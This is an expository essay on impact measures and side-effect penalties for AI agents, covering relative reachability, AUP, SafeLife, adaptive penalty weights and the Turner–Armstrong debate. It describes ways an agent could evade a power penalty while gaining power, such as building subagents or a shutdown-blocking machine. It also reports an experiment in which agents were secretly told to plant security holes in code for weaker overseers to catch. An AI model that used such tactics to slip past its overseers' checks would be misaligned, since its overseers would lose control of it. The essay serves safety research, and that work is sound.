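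In their gridworlds, the agent without the imaginary companion interfered with the sushi once per episode, and the agent with it never did. Both agents went around a vase and kept the box out of the corner. In a puzzle with two boxes and two coins to collect, both agents caused no side effects, while an agent rewarded only for being able to return to its starting state caused two per episode, as many as an agent with no such reward. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. An agent that used a small neural network to estimate the values instead caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 without it.

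AUP measures changes in the agent's ability to achieve goals instead of its ability to reach states. Its distance is the average, over a set of reward functions, of how much the agent's attainable utility differs between the actual state and the baseline. If each reward function gives 1 for reaching one particular state and 0 otherwise, this is roughly relative reachability, except that AUP penalizes increases as well as decreases. AUP is therefore closer to a penalty on power, but it also penalizes helpful changes more, as Krakovna and colleagues point out.

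Averaging over random goals gives the ten vases nearly the opposite weighting. If each final state has a uniform random reward, as at the fork, breaking the first vase cuts the number of reachable states from 1,024 to 512 and lowers the average reward of the best reachable state by about 0.001. Breaking the last one cuts the number from 2 to 1 and lowers that average by about 0.17. Nobody who owns ten vases values them in either way. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, but this would make the formula depend on human preferences, which it was supposed to avoid.

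### The first AUP formula

The version that Turner and colleagues published in 2019 is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × [sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|] / [sum over i of Q_i(s, ∅)]

R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s. The designers supply a list of auxiliary goals, numbered by i, which need not relate to the task. Q_i(s, a) is the Q∗ of action a in state s when the rewards come from goal i. ∅ means doing nothing, so each difference measures how much the action changes one attainable utility compared with doing nothing for one step. The vertical bars make both losses and gains positive.

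The denominator is there because the units of a goal are arbitrary. Multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by ten would multiply both the numerator and the denominator by ten, so the penalty would stay the same. For example, suppose the agent could achieve 10, 20 and 10 on three goals after doing nothing, and 10, 14 and 6 after pushing a crate into a corner. The changes add up to 10, the total ability after doing nothing is 40, and the penalty is λ/4.

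If an action makes the agent 5 points better at one goal and 5 points worse at another, its average attainable utility, and so its power, stays the same. AUP still penalises the action for 10 points of change, because it adds gains and losses together, so it penalises more than power. Turner and colleagues had a different purpose for it, which was to let designers correct their mistakes. They describe a repeated game in which people write a reward function, watch the agent, and then rewrite the function. People can correct a robot that goes to the wrong part of the factory, but correction comes too late if the robot has already wrecked the equipment. Turner and colleagues argued that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one.

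Turner and colleagues tested this in five gridworlds. In three of them, the agent had to get past a crate without wedging it into a corner, get past a pacing person without bumping into them, or leave alone a pallet moving towards someone. The fourth had the vase on its conveyor belt, and the fifth had an off-switch. The agent could move in four directions or stay put, for at most 20 steps, and earned 1 for completing the task. The researchers subtracted 2 for the side effect in a score that the agent never saw. By default, they used 30 auxiliary goals, each of which assigned a random reward between 0 and 1 to every state, and trained the agent for 6,000 episodes.

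Five random goals were enough, although one might have expected to need an enormous number, because hardly any random goal resembles "don't wedge the crate". Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that attainable utilities for different goals rise and fall together. However, the agent that learned without a model of the world failed with the off-switch, because a one-step comparison does not capture a delayed effect.

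The abstract of the first version, *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), reports that AUP matched or outperformed relative reachability, but the two methods had different baselines. When Krakovna and colleagues gave both the one-step baseline, the methods did equally well in the restaurant, vase and box tests, so the choice of baseline may explain much of AUP's advantage.

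### From dozens of states to billions

A gridworld of this kind has a few dozen states, and its designers build one possible side effect into each level. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) instead uses SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life with billions of states. The agent moves around a large grid, creating and destroying cells next to it. It earns reward for building grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. Green patterns earn nothing, and many are so fragile that the agent can wreck them by walking past. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

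Learning 30 random goals in such a world would take far too long, so Turner and colleagues used one. The agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps, a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number, and that number became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this meaningless goal, and another 3.9 million steps learning the task with the AUP penalty. The table compares this agent with one trained without a penalty. The last column describes a cruder agent that was penalized for every cell that differed from its starting state.

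| Task | AUP: side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | AUP: reward | Agent charged for any change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, few green patterns | 28% | higher | few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | equal | fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build grey cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower | fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
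| Build grey cells while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

The bottom row is the most informative. In the other tasks, little changes unless the agent changes it, so the starting state is a good baseline and the cruder penalty works well. In the bottom row's task, new cells keep appearing and that penalty fails, but AUP still cuts side effects by more than half. The extra reward is probably an accident of training, because a penalty can't raise the task reward of an agent that already plays as well as possible.

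These results are old, but they show more than the gridworld results did. Nobody told the agent about green cells, yet a goal with no apparent meaning protected many of them. Still, 28 per cent of the damage remained in the best case and 75 per cent in the worst, so the penalty reduced damage but did not reliably prevent it. Turner and colleagues also tested the agents mainly in their training environments. When they drew a new environment for every episode, side effects tended to rise, although AUP still caused fewer than the unpenalised agent.

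The SafeLife experiments support the modest hope that a side-effect penalty makes agents break fewer things. They provide almost no evidence about the more ambitious hope that it also limits power-seeking, because the agents had almost no power to gain. A SafeLife agent can't acquire a second body or persuade anyone of anything. The agents were also mediocre players, so they were unlikely to expose flaws in the penalty formula.

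### Setting the weight

Suppose the three end states on the right of the fork are each worth 1 to the agent and the one on the left is worth 0. Turning right gives the agent a power of 3/4 and turning left gives it 1/2, so a penalty of λ times the difference subtracts λ/4 from the value of turning right. The agent still turns right unless λ exceeds 4. If all the rewards were ten times larger, an agent without a penalty would behave exactly as before, but λ would have to exceed 40 to stop the penalized agent from turning right.

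The denominator in the AUP formula doesn't solve this, because it cancels the units of the auxiliary goals but not those of the task. In the 2019 gridworlds, reaching the goal square ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue the auxiliary goals. The penalty fraction was therefore exactly 1, and finishing the task, which had a reward of 1, was worth 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished. If the reward had been 10, that threshold would have been 10. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues tried final λ values of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. The agent became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving altogether as λ rose further.

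Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a λ so high that the agent does nothing useful, then lowering it until the agent becomes effective. Krakovna and colleagues used a similar rule in 2020, choosing the highest weight that still let the agent complete its task. In 2018 they had instead picked the weight that did best on a hidden score that included the side effects. This fairly tests whether *any* weight works, but designers who had such a score outside a gridworld could use it as the reward.

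Gradually lowering the penalty's weight, λ, is only safe if the mildest useful plan appears first. In the gridworlds it does, because every plan that succeeds earns the same reward of 1. Where rewards differ, the first plan to appear is the one with the most reward per unit of penalty. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 per widget, and can either make one widget with a penalty of 0.1 or seize a factory and make 1,000 with a penalty of 50. Above λ = 20, it does nothing. Just below 20, seizing the factory becomes worthwhile, but the single widget's weighted penalty is still almost 2, which exceeds its reward. No value of λ makes the single widget the best option, so as the designers lower λ, the agent goes straight from doing nothing to seizing the factory. Rewarding only the first widget would restore the safe order, but the agent would then make only one.

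The rule also works only if designers stop lowering the penalty in time. Turner's worry about competition applies here, because a firm that lowers it slightly further than its rivals gets a more useful agent.

### Adjusting the weight during use

In May 2026, Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, proposed letting λ change while the agent works. Their system chooses among several candidate actions, one of which is a safe fallback. The agent gives each candidate a utility, and a group of weaker overseers give each a score. The penalty adds up how much each overseer's score for a candidate differs from the same overseer's score for the fallback. This is the top half of the AUP fraction with scores in place of attainable utilities. After every action, the system receives a loss between 0 (harmless) and 1, and then sets

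new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

where α is the rate of harm that the designers will tolerate and η (eta) is a step size. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions cancel one harmful one, so λ can hover around a steady level only if about one action in twenty does harm.

Overman and Bayati prove that after n actions the average loss is at most

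α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1] / n

Here λ₀ is the initial weight and λ̄ is the weight at which the fallback is always chosen. λ̄ is the largest value, across all actions, of the action's utility advantage over the fallback divided by its penalty. At the fork, with left as the fallback, that is 1 divided by 1/4, or 4, as before. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one picked by an adversary. It assumes that the fallback never does harm, that every other action carries some penalty, and that the system learns the true loss. Late reports and random errors weaken the guarantee only slightly, but a consistent error does not fade. For example, if an agent gains power and nobody notices, the system records a loss of zero and lowers λ.

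In the main test, Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. The most thorough patch had a 50 per cent chance of coming from an agent secretly instructed to insert a security hole. The quickest patch was the fallback. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch with only four random files from the project for context. With α at 5 per cent, 5.0 per cent of the chosen patches contained a planted hole, and with α at 10 per cent, 9.7 per cent did. Without a penalty, 55 per cent did.

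The match with the target shows that the controller works, but it is little evidence that the overseers are useful, because the controller would push the rate towards α even if they were nearly useless. A better measure of their usefulness is the share of problems solved, which was 12.0 per cent with the fallback alone, 29.0 per cent without a penalty, and 14.3 per cent with α at 5 per cent. Without overseers, a designer who used the thorough patch for one problem in eleven, chosen at random, and the quick patch for the rest would expect a 5.0 per cent rate of planted holes and 13.5 per cent of problems solved. The reviews therefore added less than one percentage point, or two to three problems out of 300. A firm that switched the penalty off would solve twice as many problems, which gives a sense of the competitive pressure that worried Turner.

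The method did better in text adventures with moral choices. In one of them, with α at 10 per cent, the agent committed violations on 8.2 per cent of its moves instead of 30 per cent, and kept 76 per cent of its reward. The method also adapted when Overman and Bayati raised the probability of sabotage from 20 to 80 per cent partway through the software test. The rate of planted holes stayed at 6.1 per cent against a target of 5 per cent, compared with 18.2 per cent under a majority vote with an adjustable threshold.

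They also compared their method, which adjusts λ, with AUP at a fixed λ in a gridworld where animals are common in summer and scarce in winter. Their method earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for fixed λ, at nearly the same rate of harmful steps. In the example runs, it harmed fewer animals than fixed λ in summer (61 compared with 88) but more in winter (55 compared with 19), because it took more risks when animals were scarce.

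This method is a poor fit for a penalty on power because λ rises only after something has gone wrong. Suppose an agent meets the fork again and again, turning right counts as a full harm, λ starts at 0 and η is 0.1. Even with α set to zero, the agent turns right 40 times before λ reaches 4, and 400 times if the rewards are ten times larger. The designers could start with a very high λ, but with α at zero it would never come down, and the agent would stay idle. With α above zero, λ falls until harm begins. Waiting for harm is tolerable with security holes that someone can find and patch, but after a successful takeover nobody would be able to raise λ. Overman and Bayati concede that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and needs separate monitoring for them.

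## How an agent can meet the penalty and still gain power

In 2020 Turner asked how well AUP would work on an agent far more capable than the SafeLife players, one that could instantly find the best policy for any goal. Such an agent could easily avoid breaking vases. As a test case, he looked for an objective whose best policy would put a strawberry on a plate without also taking over the world, and he revised the formula four times.

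### Staying switched on as a stand-in for power

Turner began with the first AUP formula and a single auxiliary goal, survival, which gives 1 for every step that the agent is switched on and 0 otherwise. The penalty for action a in state s is then

λ × |Q_survival(s, a) − Q_survival(s, ∅)| / Q_survival(s, ∅)

where ∅ again means doing nothing for one step. Gathering resources, dodging a shutdown and taking over the world all make an agent harder to switch off, so they all raise Q_survival. Turner thought that with a longer comparison, say a week of waiting after each option, this penalty would catch all the classic catastrophe scenarios, and the designers would not have to put in any information about human values.

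Survival is only a stand-in for power, and a clever enough agent could gain power without changing its measured ability to survive. Suppose Q_survival, the total the agent would get by acting purely to survive, is 50 if it does nothing and 90 if it controls the building (invented figures). Before taking control, the agent builds a machine that watches its behaviour and holds that total to 50 if it ever starts acting purely to survive. Q_survival is now 50 with or without the building, so the penalty is zero. The machine never restricts the agent in practice, because the agent wants to make widgets and has no intention of acting purely to survive.

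Turner later said that an agent could get around random auxiliary goals in much the same way, and that it could also get around relative reachability, as far as he could tell.

### Penalising the agent's own goal

Turner's first repair was to drop the stand-in and put the task reward R in its place:

λ × |Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, ∅)| / Q_R(s, ∅)

An agent with task R seeks power because power helps it achieve R. If its utility function penalizes it whenever it becomes more able to achieve R, then the penalty applies to the same ability the agent seeks, and no machine can increase that ability without incurring the penalty.

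In the workshop, the drawback is that no value of λ makes the robot stay at the bench and make widgets. Suppose the robot can also wait, which gives no reward and leaves it where it is. At the bench, waiting is worth 0.9 × 27 = 24.3, making a widget and then doing as well as possible is worth 25.3, and expanding is worth 27. The penalty is therefore 1/24.3 of λ, about 0.04λ, for each widget made at the bench, and 2.7/24.3 of λ, about 0.11λ, for expanding. Each round of production in the plant adds about another 0.11λ. The robot's best policy is still to expand when λ is below 24.3, and to do nothing when λ is above 24.3.

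Victoria Krakovna, lead author on the relative reachability work, expected this sort of result. She argued that, in general, a penalty on the agent's own goal directly opposes the task, so the agent will probably either optimise the task as before or do nothing, depending on λ.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the idea made sense even in words. He thought that optimising for something over time largely means putting yourself in a position to get more of it later, so he didn't see how an agent could do one without the other. Turner answered with the example of a factory owner who tells a manager to make a lot of paperclips this month, and threatens to fire him if he increases production capacity or upgrades the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. There is also a clear difference between making ten paperclips a day and making ten a day while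 controlling a conglomerate that could make millions.

Shah replied that the instruction sounds clear only because it names the forbidden things. He asked whether the manager may repair a machine that breaks, make people work longer hours, or switch to a different steel that lowers the defect rate, and said he didn't know which of these count as increasing capacity. He also asked what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer. Turner called these good questions but kept his intuition that there was something in the idea. People recognise the difference in the conglomerate example at once, but a formula would have to classify cases like Shah's thousands of times a day.

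### Three further repairs

The robot pays for making widgets at the bench because Q_R includes the reward for the widget itself. Turner had meant to charge only for power, so he removed the immediate reward and compared only what the agent could achieve afterwards. Write V∗(after a) for its attainable utility for R in the state that follows action a, averaged over chance events if there are any. The penalty becomes

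λ × |V∗(after a) − V∗(after ∅)| / Q_R(s, ∅)

Making a widget leaves the robot at the bench, as waiting does, so it now incurs no penalty. Expanding leads to a state worth 30 instead of 27 and incurs a penalty of 3λ/24.3, or about 0.12λ. Once λ exceeds about 138, the robot stays at the bench and makes widgets, as the designers wanted. However, the agent incurs no penalty for anything it can grab in a single step. Evan Hubinger, also an AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if an agent that greedily took the largest immediate reward would be safe. The repair also puts harmless long-term plans at a disadvantage. A plan that yields a larger reward after ten steps may be penalized at every step, while an action that yields a reward of 1 immediately is not penalized.

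Turner next changed the denominator. Dividing by Q_R(s, ∅) makes the penalty for a given gain smaller when the agent can already achieve a lot. If the agent's total after waiting is 300, the penalty for a gain of 3 is only 0.01λ. Turner thought this was the wrong way round. On a scale where 1 is the most the agent could get, he guessed that it could go from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers and taking some basic security precautions, but that going from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably mean taking power away from people. So he divided instead by what the agent loses by waiting one step, V∗(s) − Q_R(s, ∅), and added that the agent should do nothing if that loss is zero. At the bench the loss is 27 − 24.3 = 2.7, so the penalty for expanding is now 3λ/2.7, or 1.11λ, and a λ of about 15 is enough to prevent it.

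One critic soon noticed that this denominator has its own weakness. When waiting would lose the agent a lot of reward, the denominator is large and the penalty for any gain in power is small. If the robot at the bench also had a chance, for this step only, to collect a bonus of 100, waiting would lose it 100 and the penalty for expanding would drop from 1.11λ to 0.03λ. The robot would have to give up the bonus to expand at this lower penalty. The critic imagined an agent that gives up its chance to colonise distant galaxies so that it can take control of the Milky Way with little penalty. Turner thought that limiting the reward to a range from 0 to 1 would probably prevent this, since a sensible plan might then get a fifth of the maximum, leaving less to gain from such tricks.

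The last repair was to charge only for increases:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × max(V∗(after a) − V∗(after ∅), 0) / (V∗(s) − Q_R(s, ∅))

A modest plan often leaves an agent less able to achieve its goal than it could have been, because the agent passes up chances to do better. Turner saw no reason to penalize that loss, or the loss from using up a reward that is available only once. Exempting these losses makes no difference in the workshop, because no action there makes the robot less able to achieve its goal.

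| Penalty in the workshop | One widget at the bench | Expanding | What the robot does as λ rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own goal | 0.04λ | 0.11λ | expands, then does nothing above 24.3 |
| Immediate reward removed | 0 | 0.12λ | expands, then makes widgets at the bench above 138 |
| Divided by the cost of waiting | 0 | 1.11λ | expands, then makes widgets at the bench above 15.3 |
| Increases only | 0 | 1.11λ | the same |

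By this point the formula protects things only by limiting the agent's power. An agent that smashes a vase on its way to the strawberry incurs no penalty unless the vase helps with strawberries. Krakovna gave a worse example. Suppose an AI system in a biology laboratory earns reward for designing new viruses. It is penalised for reading textbooks, because that makes it better at designing viruses. If it carelessly lets a virus escape and starts a pandemic, it incurs no penalty, because the pandemic doesn't help it design more viruses. Turner's defence rests on the catastrophic convergence conjecture, according to which agents with bad goals cause catastrophes because they want power. Krakovna was not convinced. She argued that the world is fragile and that a very capable system could cause a disaster without taking over anything.

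### What the last formula charges for

If the plant produced 30 widgets per step instead of 3, expanding would bring ten times as much, but the penalty under the last formula would still be 1.11λ. The state after expanding would be worth 300, the state after waiting would be worth 270, and the loss from waiting would be 27. The fraction would be (300 − 270)/27, or 30/27, the same as before, because the tenfold increase multiplies both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out.

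The numerator is also a strange measure of power. The state after waiting is worth 270 only because the robot could still expand on the next step, so the difference of 30 is what the robot loses by expanding one step late. No part of the formula compares expanding with never expanding.

Shah showed that, in general, if reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic, every step of the best policy incurs a penalty of λ/γ, as long as the step is better than waiting. The penalty is the same however much or little power the step brings, which is a serious defect in something meant to measure power. If the penalties are discounted like the rewards, their total is finite, and a small enough λ still permits the best policy. Shah left them undiscounted, so he concluded that the total is infinite and that the agent could never follow the best policy indefinitely.

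Shah also tried replacing the denominator with a constant, so that larger gains are penalized more. He found that if waiting changes nothing and the agent never does worse than it would by waiting, the penalty at each step is proportional to V∗ of the agent's current state, apart from a fixed amount that the agent's choices don't affect. In the workshop, with the constant set to 1, the proportional part is 3λ per step in the plant and 2.7λ per step at the bench. This penalizes the agent for being in any state that is good for its task, and Shah thought it was closer to telling an agent not to do too well than to measuring its power.

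Turner tested the last formula only in the off-switch gridworld, which he called Correction. The switch shuts the agent down after two turns, before it can reach its goal, unless the agent disables the switch on the way. With the first AUP formula and a one-step comparison, the agent disables the switch and finishes the level whenever λ is at most 1. Disabling the switch adds almost no penalty, because an agent that waited one step and then pursued an auxiliary goal would usually disable the switch anyway. The only large penalty is for finishing the level. With the last formula, the agent disables the switch only when λ is at most 0.125.

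This apparent eightfold improvement in the threshold seems to reflect the length of the walk more than any reluctance to resist shutdown. The agent now incurs no penalty for finishing the level and a penalty of about λ for each useful move before that. Eight such moves would add up to a penalty of 8λ, which cancels the reward of 1 when λ is 0.125. An agent with a slightly larger λ would also refuse to walk nine squares across an empty room to a goal, even if the room had no switch.

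Turner presented the test only as a sanity check and said richer environments were needed. Krakovna proposed one with three outcomes: the agent puts the strawberry on the plate, puts it there and takes over the world, or does nothing. She wanted an agent that chose the first outcome and didn't just switch between the other two as λ changed.

### Armstrong's gridworld

Stuart Armstrong, who had designed impact measures himself and spent years looking for flaws in them, thought the problem was that the penalty measures only the agent's own abilities. V∗ is what the agent itself could achieve if it adopted the best policy for some goal. If the agent builds a subagent, a second machine that acts separately, V∗ may not include the subagent's abilities.

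In Armstrong's gridworld, an agent gets a reward of 1 when any robot first steps on a blue button. The auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 when any robot first steps on a red button. From d squares away, the agent's attainable utility for the red button is γ to the power d, where γ is the discount factor. The agent starts 8 squares away, so with γ = 0.9 its attainable utility is 0.43. The baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. Nothing else in this world moves, so the baseline value stays at 0.43. Armstrong first considers a penalty on increases only, so the agent is penalized whenever it is less than 8 squares from the red button.

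The short corridor to the blue button passes near the red one. If the penalty is heavy, an agent on its own has to take a long corridor instead, which takes 28 turns. But parts for a second robot lie next to where the agent starts, and that robot could go through the short corridor in 9 turns. Building the robot is the faster option if construction takes fewer than 19 turns. If construction takes 10, the blue button is worth 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14, compared with 0.9²⁸, or about 0.05, if the agent takes the long corridor itself.

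When the second robot is right beside the red button, it could step on the button in one move, so its own attainable utility for that goal would be 0.9. But the penalty depends on what the first agent could do. The first agent is still 8 squares away, so its attainable utility is still 0.43 and it receives no penalty.

This works only because the agent has given up control of the second robot. If the robot would obey an order to step on the red button, the agent could get the button pressed within a turn or so. Its measured power would then jump, and it would be penalized. An agent under this penalty therefore does better with a subagent that won't take its orders.

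Designers could include the subagent's abilities in the penalty, but they would first have to define a subagent. Armstrong imagines replacing the second robot with a boulder that rolls down the corridor and lands on the blue button. It makes little sense to ask how much the boulder could have achieved if it had wanted to turn towards the red button. But the laws of physics determine the robot's path through its program, just as they determine the boulder's path through its momentum. A formula that counts what the robot could have done therefore needs some principle for leaving out the boulder.

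The penalty still constrains the subagent somewhat in this example. If the short corridor ran over the red button, the agent could get the button pressed by letting the subagent continue, and the agent's measured power would rise as the subagent approached. So the penalty still discourages pressing the red button, even though it no longer limits the *ability* to press it. This defeats most of the purpose of a penalty on power. Designers who wanted a machine that couldn't empty a bank account would get one that could but had not yet done so.

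The one-step baseline removes even that restriction. An agent that does nothing is already in the baseline state, so its penalty is zero by definition. Once the subagent exists, the agent can do nothing forever, and the penalty stays at zero whatever the subagent does. Only building the subagent could incur a penalty, and Armstrong shows that in his gridworld it needn't, because the agent's own shortest route to the red button never changes length. Looking several steps ahead helps only if the imagined steps are the same as the agent's real ones, because otherwise the subagent can behave differently in the two cases.

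### Tying one's own hands

Armstrong thought subagents were just a clear illustration of a wider problem. An agent can satisfy any penalty defined by its own future options if it can restrict those options. Suppose the agent in the gridworld could lock its legs so that it couldn't turn while walking. It could then go straight down the short corridor and past the red button without increasing its ability to reach the button, because it couldn't turn towards it. The agent would still do everything it wanted, and would give up only something it never meant to do. The machine that limits survival in Turner's first example works in the same way.

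Such a trick does not help an agent that has to avoid *losing* options. Armstrong changed the layout so that the red button was 15 squares from the start and the agent and subagent had only one pair of legs between them. If the agent gives its legs to the subagent, it can no longer reach the red button, and a penalty on losses applies to the full drop from 0.9¹⁵ to 0. The agent avoids this penalty only if the subagent will take orders or will itself press the red button in time, and in either case the ability that the penalty protects remains.

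| Does the penalty survive a subagent? | Compared with skipping the latest action | Compared with never having acted |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on losing ability | no | yes |
| Penalty on gaining ability | no | mostly not |

AUP in its original form penalizes both losses and gains, so the agent and its subagent have to avoid both. In the first layout, for instance, a subagent with the only pair of legs could wait near the red button, ready to obey, but always take exactly 8 turns to get there. Armstrong compares this to someone who has to keep little cash in his pocket without losing the ability to get more. He can spend the cash and keep his bank card.

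Relative reachability, which penalizes lost options, does better in Armstrong's analysis than AUP, which was supposed to limit power. This is of little help to anyone who wants to penalize power, because relative reachability doesn't penalize an agent for becoming extremely powerful. It also works only when the baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted, and that baseline gives an agent that cures someone a reason to undo the cure.

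Armstrong proved some of this in general terms, but the examples are tiny, and a real agent would face many more conditions at once. One reader suggested that with many auxiliary goals, a powerful subagent might be unable to do much while keeping all of the agent's figures steady. Armstrong answered that a subagent capable of taking over the world should also be capable of keeping those figures steady, and that it doesn't need to reduce the penalty to zero, only below what the agent would otherwise incur. Any useful agent probably incurs some penalty.

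### Turner's replies

Turner thought that penalising the agent's own goal closed this loophole. If a subagent held the agent's ability to achieve R steady, the agent would seem to have spoiled its own prospects, so why would it build one? He supported this with an inequality. The penalised reward is never larger than R, so in every state

V∗ for R ≥ V∗ for the penalised reward

The designers know R. Turner argued that if they can stop the agent from becoming much more able to achieve R, they also limit how much it can gain under the penalised objective.

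The inequality is correct, but the ceiling is very high from the start. In the workshop, it is already 27 at the bench. Turner noted in passing that the penalised value could still rise as far as the ceiling, and said this didn't strike him as a big deal. It seems like a big deal for an agent that could eventually control a great deal, because the ceiling includes everything it could ever control. Armstrong made a similar point about AUP in general. A capable agent starts with enormous *potential* power, and the penalty is supposed to stop it from turning that into actual power.

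He also found a way round the repaired formula, related to a problem that an online commenter had raised earlier. While the agent builds a subagent, it is penalised for the difference in attainable utility between carrying on and pausing for one step. Normally there is a difference because pausing delays the subagent by a step. But the agent could design the subagent to waste a step if it is finished on time, and to waste none if it is finished a step late. Carrying on and pausing then lead to the same attainable utility, so the penalty is zero. Once the subagent is running, the agent does nothing, which is never penalised, and the subagent pursues R with no penalty of its own. Apart from the one-step delay, the agent's prospects are unharmed, because R rewards widgets no matter who makes them.

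The penalty could compare each action with the average result of a random action instead of with doing nothing, so that doing nothing would no longer automatically have zero penalty. Turner had considered this but distrusted it as the kind of clever idea that goes wrong in ways that are hard to notice. It would also fail if the subagent left the agent so helpless that all its actions had the same result, because every difference would again be zero.

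Turner accepted Armstrong's diagnosis and wondered whether another design would remove the incentive. He mainly replied that people had repeatedly announced that some problem doomed AUP, and each time the problem had turned out to be a design choice he could change. He cited Laplace's rule of succession, under which the chance of another success after n successes in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2), and said he would be surprised if this problem proved insurmountable. Armstrong, half joking, applied the same rule to his own record of breaking impact measures that people had said would work, and expected to break the next one.

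Both of them were counting the same events, since each flaw Turner repaired was also one that someone had found in a formula he had overrated. The number of repairs doesn't show whether more flaws will turn up. Turner had a reason to think they would stop appearing, because the underlying idea is simple and, in his view, correct. But this flaw had survived all four repairs, which he acknowledged was some evidence, though not strong evidence, that it was harder to fix than the others.

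He also argued that the formula needn't be perfect. If the penalty for catastrophic plans is, for example, ten times the penalty for the most drastic reasonable plan, then as designers gradually lower λ, the agent will choose the reasonable plan before a catastrophic one. This works as long as the reasonable plan yields at least a tenth of the utility a catastrophe would. But the last formula penalizes any one step by at most about λ, so a takeover incurs ten times the penalty of an honest plan only if it takes roughly ten times as many steps, and a takeover through Armstrong's subagent incurs almost no penalty.

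Turner's pessimism on AXRP the following year was therefore partly a continuation of earlier doubts. At the end of the same series of essays, in 2020, he gave a 35 per cent chance that some simple formula avoids catastrophe in this way, even for an agent that pursues exactly the objective it is given. He also thought it 65 per cent likely that basing the penalty on the agent's own goal was the better approach for superhuman agents, although he later said he was sympathetic to the arguments of Shah and others that this version wasn't quite right. Armstrong had no proof of impossibility either. He felt that all impact measures failed for the same reason but admitted he couldn't say what it was, and he was surprised that the half of AUP that penalises losses had held up.

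## End states, histories and what a utility function can express

Turner and Armstrong argued about particular formulas, and neither could show that every utility function fails. In one sense it is easy to show that some function always succeeds. Choose any behaviour, such as a robot that makes widgets at its bench and stops whenever its owner asks. Let h be the history of the whole world in which the robot behaves like that, and define

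U(history) = 1 if the history is h, and 0 otherwise

Only the chosen behaviour produces h, so a robot that maximises U does what we wanted. If chance plays a part, U can give 1 to every history that the behaviour might produce. Turner mentioned this function on AXRP and granted that humanity trivially maximises it, because whatever people end up doing scores 1. He didn't think it was a good language for specifying goals. One commentator calls it the Texas sharpshooter utility function, after the man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole.

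### Why it is no use to a designer

The designers have to know h before they can write U. If they already knew what the robot should do in every situation, they could program it to do that and wouldn't need a utility function. They also couldn't list every situation, because a robot that has received 300 yes-or-no signals could have received any of 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Some behaviour has a short description, but then the designers' main work is finding that description.

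Small errors in such a function can also bring back the problem it was meant to avoid. Shah's version gives the agent 1 point for each action that the chosen policy would take after the history so far, and 0 for any other action. Suppose the policy has the robot shut itself down at the third step. The robot earns 3 points if it obeys, but 99 if it stays on at that step and follows the policy at every other step up to the hundredth. A researcher who had published a similar construction noticed this and proposed giving 0 for every step after the first deviation, which leaves the disobedient robot with 2 points. The problem didn't arise for Shah because he had assumed an agent that acts forever.

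Two utility functions can also produce the same ordinary behaviour but different incentives to seek power. Suppose a robot's utility depends only on its twitches. If every twitch is worth 1, the robot has a reason to guard against breakdowns and gather spare parts so that it can twitch for longer. If the twitch at step t is worth 1/3ᵗ, each twitch is worth twice as much as all the later ones together, so the robot never skips one to protect the rest. Someone who watched it twitch in an empty room couldn't tell which function it was maximising.

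### What the function can depend on

In the workshop, an end-state utility function could depend on how many widgets are on the shelf and who holds the keys to the plant, but not on how the widgets got there.

A function of state-action pairs gives a number to each action in each state, and the agent adds up the numbers as it goes. The workshop's reward function has this form. The designers could subtract 100 whenever the robot chooses "expand" at the bench, and the robot would stay at the bench. Such a function can forbid an action, but it can't reward a pattern spread over time unless the current state contains some record of the earlier steps. Shah's example is a musician who wants to play a great song from beginning to end. He would not get what he wants by playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the others.

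A history utility function can depend on everything that happens, in any combination, so it can reward the whole song. It can also express the wish to write a book that at least one person reads in every year of the next thousand. The world may not contain enough information at any single moment to settle whether that wish came true, because the records for some years may be lost or false. End-state functions and sums over state-action pairs are both special cases of history functions.

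The choice between these forms can decide whether behaviour looks foolish. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist, describes a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap an onion pizza for a pineapple one, then keeps swapping between pineapple and mushroom for a cent each time. After 101 swaps he has a pineapple pizza and has spent $1.01, though he could have stopped at the same pizza after one cent. If he cares only about the pizza and the money he ends up with, he has wasted a dollar by his own standards. A restaurant could keep taking his money this way indefinitely, which economists call a money pump.

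But he might have no interest in pizza and enjoy making the waiter run to the kitchen. In that case he has bought 101 trips at a cent each, a low price for something he enjoys. His behaviour is the same in both cases, so you would have to ask him or know how he makes decisions to find out whether he is confused or enjoys the trips.

### Whether capable agents must maximise utility

Money pumps matter here because of an argument that a very capable agent must maximise utility, and that a utility maximiser will probably seek power. The argument usually appeals to a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern about choices between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with probabilities attached. The theorem has four axioms:

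- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better.
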